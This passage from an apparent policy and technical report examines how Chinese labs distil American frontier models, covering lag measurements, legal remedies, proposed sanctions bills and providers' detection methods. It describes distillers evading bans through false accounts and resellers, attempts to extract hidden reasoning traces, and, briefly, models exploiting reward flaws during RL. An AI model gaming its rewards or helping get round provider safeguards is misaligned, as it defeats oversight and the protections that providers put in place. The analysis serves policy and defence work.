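RL needs tasks and software to judge the results, as well as the model's own attempts. Millidge says that getting a model to succeed occasionally is rarely the main difficulty. The harder problems include building a wide enough variety of tasks, stopping the model from earning rewards by exploiting flaws in them, and handling automatic checks that are sometimes wrong. A large training system also has to handle attempts written by a slightly older version of the model than the one it is updating. Examples from Claude don't help with any of these problems, although a company could use Claude to help write the software.

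Similarly, Lambert says that a laboratory that has done its first round of fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers still has "a ton of work" to do before its model performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It has to generate and filter more examples, then do extensive RL.

Staff are cheaper in China for reasons unrelated to distillation. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are around twice as high. A low overall budget is therefore weak evidence that a company used distillation.

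### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps its rivals. If it doubles everyone's efficiency, the ratio stays at ten to one.

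Epoch AI doubted that poorer laboratories could do this by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips encourages them to take risks, and DeepSeek has produced some notable techniques. But richer laboratories can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. The most important ideas behind today's models, including the reasoning model, came from Google and OpenAI. Some improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

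Copying published ideas helps more. For example, a small academic team working from limited public information built a program within seven months that came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program. It scored about 80% on one accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90%. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower still has to work out the missing details and complete a training run that might take three months, while the leader continues its own work. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods.

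That left distillation, which Epoch AI considered the most promising of the three. Its evidence came from three groups of models:

- **R1's students.** To reach the same scores without R1's help, a model would have needed several times more pretraining compute on graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times more or thereabouts on competition mathematics. Epoch AI distrusted such different results and looked for savings that held across many subjects.
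- **Olmo 3.** It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats six-fold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- **OpenAI's mini models.** Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the full-sized versions, yet people comparing answers preferred the full-sized GPT-5 only slightly more often.

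These savings are hard to compare. At a fixed number of parameters, training on a sixth as many tokens takes a sixth of the compute. A model with fewer parameters also takes less compute to train, but the mini models do worse on some tests, so part of the apparent saving comes from lower quality. None of the figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could cut compute several-fold while preserving a broad range of abilities.

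Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows the gap between followers and leaders several-fold but doesn't close it. If the factor were four, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had two-fifths, which is much closer but still behind. Epoch AI also warned that leaders can withhold their best models and that followers still have to run their own RL.

The essay may overstate followers' advantage, because leading laboratories also distil, often from stronger models that only they can use. Part of the several-fold saving is therefore available to both sides and does not change the ratio between them. Epoch AI considered carefully whether invention and copying change this ratio, but was less careful with distillation.

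Ten-fold gaps in training compute may be easier to close than the essay suggests, at least after a delay. Epoch AI's database gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch AI's scale of general ability. Distillation may have contributed, but so may improvements in published methods during those months, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

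### Measuring the lag

That scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI companies keep retiring old benchmarks because models get nearly everything right, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may therefore have few benchmarks in common. The index links their results through models that were evaluated on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

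The method comes from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each model gets one number for its capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The slope measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

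score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 10 points less capable should score 27%. Software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. Nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count, but a single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses.

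The original GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

| Who trails whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
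| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Kimi K3 behind the best American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. The next two rows compare open models with closed ones, whatever their country, so the first row shouldn't be read as the start of a trend. Some open-weight models are American, and some Chinese models are closed.

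The third row gives both four months and six because the lag depends on how uncertainty is treated. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This generous standard gives four months. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher gives six. Six is probably closer to what most people mean by a lag, since the average difference was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

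scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger, produced the figure for Kimi K3 from early benchmark results. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, while Claude Fable 5 scored 160. K3 came out about five weeks after Fable, so it was tempting to conclude that Moonshot was only five weeks behind. But K3 had not matched Fable overall. Its score was closest to those of American models released in February and March. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a slightly longer lag, of about six months.

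Other tests made K3 look much stronger or much weaker:

- On a private test of office work, with tasks such as making spreadsheets from large sets of files, K3 scored 1,543 and Fable 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, Fable's work would win about 54% of direct comparisons.
- People comparing web pages built by the two models preferred K3's. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives scores of 1,679 and 1,631.
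- On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, The Decoder reports that K3 got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%.

Moonshot had caught up in some commercially important skills but remained well behind in others, which explains how Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and scaling01 could reach nearly opposite conclusions within days of each other. The office-work result is hard to attribute to training for the test, because Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private.

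In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 18 points above K3's preliminary score. American models had reached K3's level in about February. The lag would have grown to nine months if K3 were still the best Chinese model, but Zhipu has released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 since July, so this doesn't measure the current lag.

A more recent figure covers only cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

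Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their strongest models. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, was available only to selected users from April, and K3 had not reached that level in July.

### Does distillation explain it?

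A lag of about half a year is surprisingly small for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and distillation could explain it. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows ten-fold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the chips would be a year behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a quarter, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold and the lag to 12 × log₁₀(2.5) months, or just under five months.

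The growth rate is an assumption, but the example shows that Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with the measured lags. The lags alone don't show how much of the saving comes from distillation, because a four-fold saving from better engineering, or from any mixture of engineering, copied ideas and distillation that multiplied to four, would produce the same five-month lag.

US agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of Chinese model development. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports both the official's account and theirs.

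For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, which showed that distillation was widespread. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. But the documents cannot show how good the leading Chinese models would have been without distillation. Many of the documents concern small, specialised models, which Beijing wants for use in manufacturing.

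Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking. Before laboratories used RL on a large scale, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers supplied much of the improvement over the base model. Now a growing share comes from RL. He gives research-level physics as an example of a field where distillation could still help, because American models are far ahead on the CritPt benchmark.

Millidge argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese laboratories "massively". They could start RL from their own models' successful attempts, or pay Chinese experts to write examples. He adds that Microsoft recently trained a reasoning model without using reasoning traces from a teacher model, though he doubts that the company removed all such traces from its web data.

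Xu saw distillation mainly as a shortcut for companies that lack good data. He expected a cut-off to cause a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies like Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses and should need distillation less. He wrote that China's lack of a data industry is a far easier problem to solve than making advanced chip-making machines.

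Later accusations weakened part of Xu's argument. When he wrote, Anthropic had named only independent laboratories, which he explained by their shortage of data. Anthropic has since attributed its largest count by far to Alibaba and has also accused Xiaomi. Either large technology companies need outside data more than Xu thought, or they distil because it is cheap, even when they could manage without it.

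The low price supports the second explanation. A company might well pay a few million dollars for a modest improvement, so the huge number of exchanges is poor evidence that it depends on them. *On Kimi K3* argues similarly that Moonshot would distil Claude even if doing so helped only a little. But companies that use false identities and risk sanctions presumably expect more than a trivial benefit.

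Both sides also have a stake in the argument. Washington uses the accusation to justify restrictions on Chinese companies, while Millidge's employer distils other companies' models and Lambert builds open models with synthetic data. On the technical question, Lambert and Millidge have the stronger case, because they can cite published methods that work without a closed teacher. R1-Zero proves that a laboratory can learn to train reasoning models this way, but not that it can do so across many fields as quickly or cheaply as with distillation, and how close a follower stays to the leader depends on speed.

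The disagreement comes partly from treating two questions as one. The agencies mostly describe how much distillation has contributed to today's Chinese models, while Xu and Millidge predict the effect of losing it. Distillation could have contributed a great deal and still be replaceable within a year.

### What would settle it

The cleanest test would be a full-scale ablation. A laboratory would put the same base model through fine-tuning and RL twice, once with the rival's text and once without, and compare the results on new, private tests. The OpenThoughts ablations compared only fine-tuning recipes, on much smaller models. The Chinese laboratories could run the full test, or may already have done so privately, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic gave no scores for its own distillation experiments.

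Researchers could also compare the accused companies with ByteDance and Tencent, which have large AI laboratories but appear in neither the agencies' list nor Anthropic's. If ByteDance's and Tencent's models were about as good as the accused companies' for the same compute, distillation would seem less important. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to interpret, because a company that has not been accused may still distil, or may have bought transcripts from someone who does.

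Another approach is to check whether the pace of progress changed when large-scale distillation began. scaling01 tried this with an index from Artificial Analysis and found that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. scaling01 does not put much weight on the result. The index leans heavily towards programming and agent tasks, which developers can improve through RL, and the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories.

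The ECI shows no such acceleration. Moonshot's score was rising by about 14 points a year and Zhipu's by 16, similar to OpenAI's 14 and slower than Anthropic's 18, even with Mythos Preview left out. *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the much larger campaigns of 2026 had not produced an obvious jump by July. That counts somewhat against the government's view, but a company that had relied on distillation all along would also show a steady trend.

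Comparing subjects might also show how much student models depend on their teachers. If they depend heavily, they should trail furthest in subjects where the teachers refuse to answer. The lag in cybersecurity, where Anthropic restricts Claude, is six to seven months, at most slightly longer than the general lag for open-weight models. Even that small difference may not be real, because the two figures cover different months and come from different methods.

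Some researchers compare the unusual words and phrases that different models tend to use, and draw family trees from the similarities. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's text to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight it deserves. At best, a family tree can show whose outputs a model was trained on, not how much the model gained from them.

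The closest thing to a cut-off from distillation began in late 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic improved their defences. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not released it by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that DeepSeek's next flagship is also stalling.

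This is the first public sign that blocking distillation can delay a leading Chinese model, but it comes from one anonymous account, and large training projects often run late. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company was still improving its models through its own engineering while the safeguards were hindering it.

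The episode is harder to learn from because the United States restricted chips at almost the same time. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule came too late to explain why GLM-5.5 was not nearly ready in November, but The Business Times reports that it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. The article gives no comparable estimate for losing access to Claude.

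If GLM-5.5 arrives a few months late and about as capable as Zhipu intended, the delay will look like the temporary setback Xu predicted. If Chinese models fall steadily further behind, supporters of the government's view will credit the safeguards, but a chip shortage would have the same effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to find a lab that had lost access to either chips or frontier models' outputs, but not both.

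## Do contracts and laws forbid it?

The leading American labs forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and suing a Chinese company for breaking one would be slow and might yield little. No American statute prohibits distillation as such, so the best legal case is usually about the fraud that distillers use to get access. Congress is considering bills that would sanction foreign distillers, but the US government doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation yet.

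### What the contracts prohibit

The three main companies' 2025 terms had similar bans on developing competing models. OpenAI barred customers from using output to develop "models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic barred business customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, and specifically from training "competing AI models". Google prohibited developing "models that compete with" the services it offered through the Gemini API.

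Many models fall somewhere between a general-purpose chatbot, which obviously competes with these companies' products, and a hospital's program for sorting letters, which probably doesn't. OpenAI's business terms removed some of the doubt by allowing customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they kept those models to themselves. The campaigns reported in early 2026 were clear-cut. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found a breach of contract, because the distillers wanted to build direct competitors.

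The companies also restrict where customers can be. OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries they serve, and mainland China is on neither. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and began refusing any company more than half owned by firms from an excluded country, wherever the company operates. These bans make a breach much easier to prove, because the provider doesn't need to find out what a Chinese customer did with the answers.

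### Whom a contract binds, and what a breach is worth

The person who opens an account accepts the terms. If she opened it for her employer, the provider can argue that the employer accepted them too. Giving a false name doesn't free her from the contract, although it makes her harder to find. But when a laboratory gets access through a reseller, the reseller accepts the terms, and the laboratory may not have agreed to any.

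A laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, has even less connection to the contract, because it has never used the provider's service. Sometimes nobody earlier in the chain has broken the terms either. The Berkeley researchers who trained imitations of ChatGPT in 2023 used conversations posted online by ordinary users, who had not trained anything. A provider could accuse a buyer of inducing the vendor to break its contract, but to win, it would normally have to show that the buyer knew about the contract and encouraged the breach. That is difficult if the vendor already had the transcripts for sale.

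A provider that proves a breach may also struggle to recover much money. Courts award damages to compensate for loss, and a distiller has often paid for the text. Everything Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took from Claude by February 2026 would have cost about $10 million at most. The provider loses far more if a better rival model takes its customers. To recover that loss, it would have to prove how much its outputs had improved the rival, which no outsider has yet measured. American courts do not normally add punitive damages for breach of contract.

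A dispute over web scraping gives some idea of what to expect. LinkedIn spent five years in court against hiQ, a small company that had copied users' profiles, partly through fake accounts. A judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Both companies were in California. It would be harder to collect money from a company whose assets are in China, or to make it obey an order to stop.

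So far the laboratories have enforced their terms mainly by closing accounts. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. Sokhansanj reviewed the possible legal claims in July 2026 and cited no suit by a frontier laboratory against a distiller. The companies may have good reasons not to sue. In court, Anthropic would have to reveal how it identifies distillers, and the defendant's lawyers would ask about the books and websites that Anthropic trained on.

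### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright is poorly suited to stopping distillation because American law protects only works with a human author. Claude's answer to a mathematics problem has no human author, unless the person who asked for it contributed enough to count as one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assigned any rights they have in outputs to their customers. Copyright does protect a model's software, but distillation doesn't copy it.

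Even if a lab owned its model's answers, it would have to explain why training on them was unlawful. American labs argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use, and in 2025 a federal judge agreed with Anthropic about training on books, but rejected its defence for keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic could hardly argue the opposite about training on Claude's text. Sokhansanj also opposes changing the law to give labs ownership of outputs, because they could then control text they did not write. He thinks patents wouldn't help the labs either, because distillation doesn't copy a patented method, and notes that the labs haven't claimed that it does.

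Trade secret law is more promising. It protects valuable information whose owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and it prohibits getting that information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. The obvious objection is that an ordinary answer from Claude is not a secret, because Anthropic sells such answers to anyone with an account.

By collecting millions of answers, a distiller might still learn something that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes, although anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj doubts that the case helps the laboratories, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the plaintiff also alleged that the defendants had copied its code. Toner, however, says that distillation could count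 as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

The claim would be strongest for hidden reasoning traces, because a provider that withholds them is plainly trying to keep them secret. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining such traces. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics. If a laboratory could show in court that a rival had obtained many hidden traces, it would have a much stronger case than the one Sokhansanj considered. However, in the one attempt Anthropic has described in detail, most requests failed.

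Distillation differs from an ordinary theft of AI secrets. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He had taken large numbers of confidential files from Google while working there, many of them about its AI chips. Prosecutors in a case like his can point to particular documents that the company kept from outsiders, whereas a distiller has only the text that the provider's model sent in reply to requests.

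### Computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits using a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused what he found. By the same reasoning, a customer with a legitimate account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers has broken a contract but probably hasn't committed computer fraud.

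The covert campaigns are different, because Anthropic had barred these companies. Sokhansanj thinks the law could apply when a distiller uses false accounts, other people's credentials or proxies to regain access after a provider has cut it off. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a public state website to obtain protected records. Distillers who use stolen API credentials are in a similar position. It is less certain whether the law covers a false account that the distiller pays for, since a court might treat a ban on Chinese customers as just another term of service.

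Just Security also considers this law a more direct fit than trade secret law, but notes that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China. The law does not cover someone who buys transcripts, because the buyer never connects to the provider's computers.

### Export controls

American export rules cover goods, software and certain technical information, and they restrict advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The export rules don't obviously apply to a model's worked solution to a mathematics problem, unless it contains controlled technical information.

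FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tougher policy, describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls. The government has since tightened those controls with a November rule on foreign data centres. The rule works through licences, according to The Business Times, so a Chinese company that rents thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia may now need one. A company that buys Claude's answers through a reseller is not renting the chips that produced them, so the new rule does not close the loophole.

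The government could probably close it. In June 2026 it temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, so officials evidently believe they can restrict access to a particular model. But Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies. A government ban on the same customers would add penalties but wouldn't make false accounts easier to spot.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

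The White House promised in its April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, that the administration would work with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns, Newsday reported. A memorandum of this kind can direct agencies' work, but it doesn't make distillation a crime or set a penalty for it.

The main proposals in Congress are the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, known as the BLADE Act. Each would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and would have it publish a list of them. Both bills also mention the Commerce Department's Entity List, a separate list of foreign companies to which Americans can't export certain goods and technology without a licence. Blocking sanctions are harsher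 than being put on the Entity List, because they freeze a company's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with the company.

| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252, the BLADE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Huizenga and Moolenaar, both Republicans | Hagerty and Scott, Republicans; Kim and Cortez Masto, Democrats |
| Entity List | A committee of several agencies votes on each company | Commerce must add every company it identifies, and their majority-owned subsidiaries |
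| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| Progress | Committee approved it in April 2026 | Introduced and sent to committee in August 2026 |

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* describes the House bill's sanctions as discretionary. Under the Senate bill, the president could waive either penalty only after certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest and explaining why. The waiver would matter a great deal for Alibaba, which runs one of the world's largest online shopping businesses and has shares listed in New York. If Commerce identified Alibaba as a distiller, the president would otherwise have to freeze all of its American property because of what its AI laboratory had done. A president who wanted good relations with Beijing would presumably use the waiver.

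The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill has made little visible progress since then, and on 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The U.S. Senate bill went to the Banking Committee on 5 August, and no later action on it appears to be public.

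A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. Two House members proposed it in October, and it would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

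### Sanctions and listings so far

The US government has punished some of the accused companies, but for reasons other than distillation. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List for helping to modernise the Chinese military. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that month that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

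The security agencies' advisory in September did not immediately change this. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October Commerce had not listed any company over distillation. In late November it put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed on the Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to suspected diversion of AI chips to China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place.

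### The case for targeting fraudulent access

In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj argues that the government should target false accounts and other ways of evading access controls, and leave distillation itself alone. Toner likewise warned the Senate against measures aimed only at distillation. She argued that it is unclear how well anyone can prevent distillation, and that a company that concentrates on detecting it may have fewer people looking for Chinese hackers who use its models for cyberattacks.

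Both bills cover much more than fraud. They define a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to develop or improve another model, if the distiller gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training on outputs. Because breaking those terms is enough by itself, a private company could change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms of service. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but wants it to require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities.

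Both bills are aimed mainly at China and Russia, but they cover any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. American citizens, companies and universities are exempt, as is anyone located in the United States. xAI could therefore go on distilling OpenAI's models without risking these sanctions. If a university in Toronto repeated Stanford's Alpaca project with its own accounts and OpenAI considered this a breach of its terms, the university would count as an attacker. Commerce would be unlikely to pursue it, but under the Senate bill, once Commerce had identified the university as an attacker, only a presidential waiver could prevent sanctions.

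Maldonado would protect such work with explicit exemptions for academic research, open-source development and security testing. She also wants the government to explain how its own AI development would comply. The Defense Department has an incentive to train models that refuse fewer military requests. She considers distilling a model the department has lawfully bought or licensed entirely different from fraud.

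A broad rule could hurt companies that have never distilled anything. Many American firms build products on open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Qwen. If laboratories owned their models' outputs, they could try to enforce that ownership against anyone using a model trained on those outputs. A small firm that had downloaded Qwen would have no way to check where Qwen's training data came from. Sokhansanj cites Nathan Lambert's point that distillation helps developers train small models, many of them open, and warns that poorly targeted restrictions would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

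Maldonado objects that the public list of attackers would probably rely on what AI companies told the government, and asks for a public summary of the evidence against each company on it. The Senate bill doesn't require one, and it forbids Commerce to publish a laboratory's confidential information without permission. Errors can easily get into such a document, as the impossible dates in the agencies' September advisory show.

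Concentrating on fraud has a drawback too, because it would do nothing about a company that breaches its contract by distilling through an account it opened honestly, and little about one that buys transcripts. The bills may not cover the trade in transcripts either. A laboratory that only buys them hasn't clearly "extracted" anything from the model, and the bills define illegal suppliers as people who provide access to accounts.

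### The case for stronger measures

Supporters of sanctions reply that closing accounts does not change distillers' incentives. Just Security argues that a company that distils an American model can expect a large benefit at almost no cost, and that some of what it learns may reach the Chinese military. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China may be deliberately staying six to twelve months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much. If Epoch AI is right that distillation cuts compute only several-fold, it can't account for savings that large, but even a smaller saving could tempt a company that expects no punishment.

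Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in three steps:

1. Commerce would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, for which it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that they threaten national security or foreign policy interests.
2. The president would declare an emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. He could then bar American cloud companies from renting the three companies computing power for training, and freeze the assets of resellers and of individual staff who had taken part.
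3. If the companies still didn't stop, he would impose blocking sanctions on the companies themselves.

At each step, the government would tell the companies what they must do to have the penalties lifted. Just Security accepts that China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process, and that the later steps would disrupt businesses and governments already using Chinese AI. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies would go further and make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Such a law could criminalise academic work that the laboratories have so far tolerated.

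Zhipu's history suggests that the first step would achieve little against distillation. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of more than 3 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026, some 17 months after Commerce put the company on the Entity List. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but doesn't stop it from buying access to Claude under a false name. It may also make distillation more attractive, because a company that can't get chips has more reason to buy a model's outputs. A listed company can also set up new subsidiaries, sometimes within weeks, and carry on through them.

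The second step is better targeted, because resellers supply several laboratories at once and depend on payment systems and cloud services that sanctions can reach. It is also the part of the plan closest to Sokhansanj's position. He accepts sanctions as a possible tool against unlawful access but expects them to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

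## Can a provider stop its outputs from being used as training data?

A provider can make unauthorised distillation slower and more expensive, but it probably can't prevent it while selling the model to the general public. It can look for distillers among its customers, hide part of what the model writes, or alter the text so that a student model learns less from it. It can also mark the text so that it can later prove a rival trained on it. Most of these measures have drawbacks for honest customers. Researchers at Oxford also found that the best-known way of altering text can stop working once the student model goes through reinforcement learning (RL).

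### Finding the traffic

A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt, which any company might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise such patterns. Its investigators also look for links between accounts, and in DeepSeek's case they found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

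Counting each account's requests is not enough to detect distillation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. A company that runs programming agents could easily send that many. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests over 20 days came from more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude averaged fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts were probably much busier than the average, but many must have looked like ordinary users.

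The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and accounts with the throughput of a large company. Providers watching for these signs would detect a campaign like Alibaba's more easily than one like Moonshot's.

Anthropic now tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic can also require customers to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans those who fail. This makes each replacement account more expensive, but it also means honest customers have to spend time on the checks and give up some privacy.

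No provider can see all of a campaign spread across several companies' models. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and the three agencies want such exchanges to include the services that pass requests to many models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies don't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the competitors would need. An obvious candidate to organise it is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

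Detectors also flag honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and that a detector flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The provider can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it will miss more distillers. Large companies and people who run benchmarks are particularly likely to be wrongly flagged because, like distillers, they send many similar requests.

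Detection has had some success. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Alibaba's far larger campaign followed, so for much of 2026 Anthropic was better at identifying distillers than at stopping them. The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests defences had improved by November, although that report relies on one anonymous source.

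### Showing less of the reasoning

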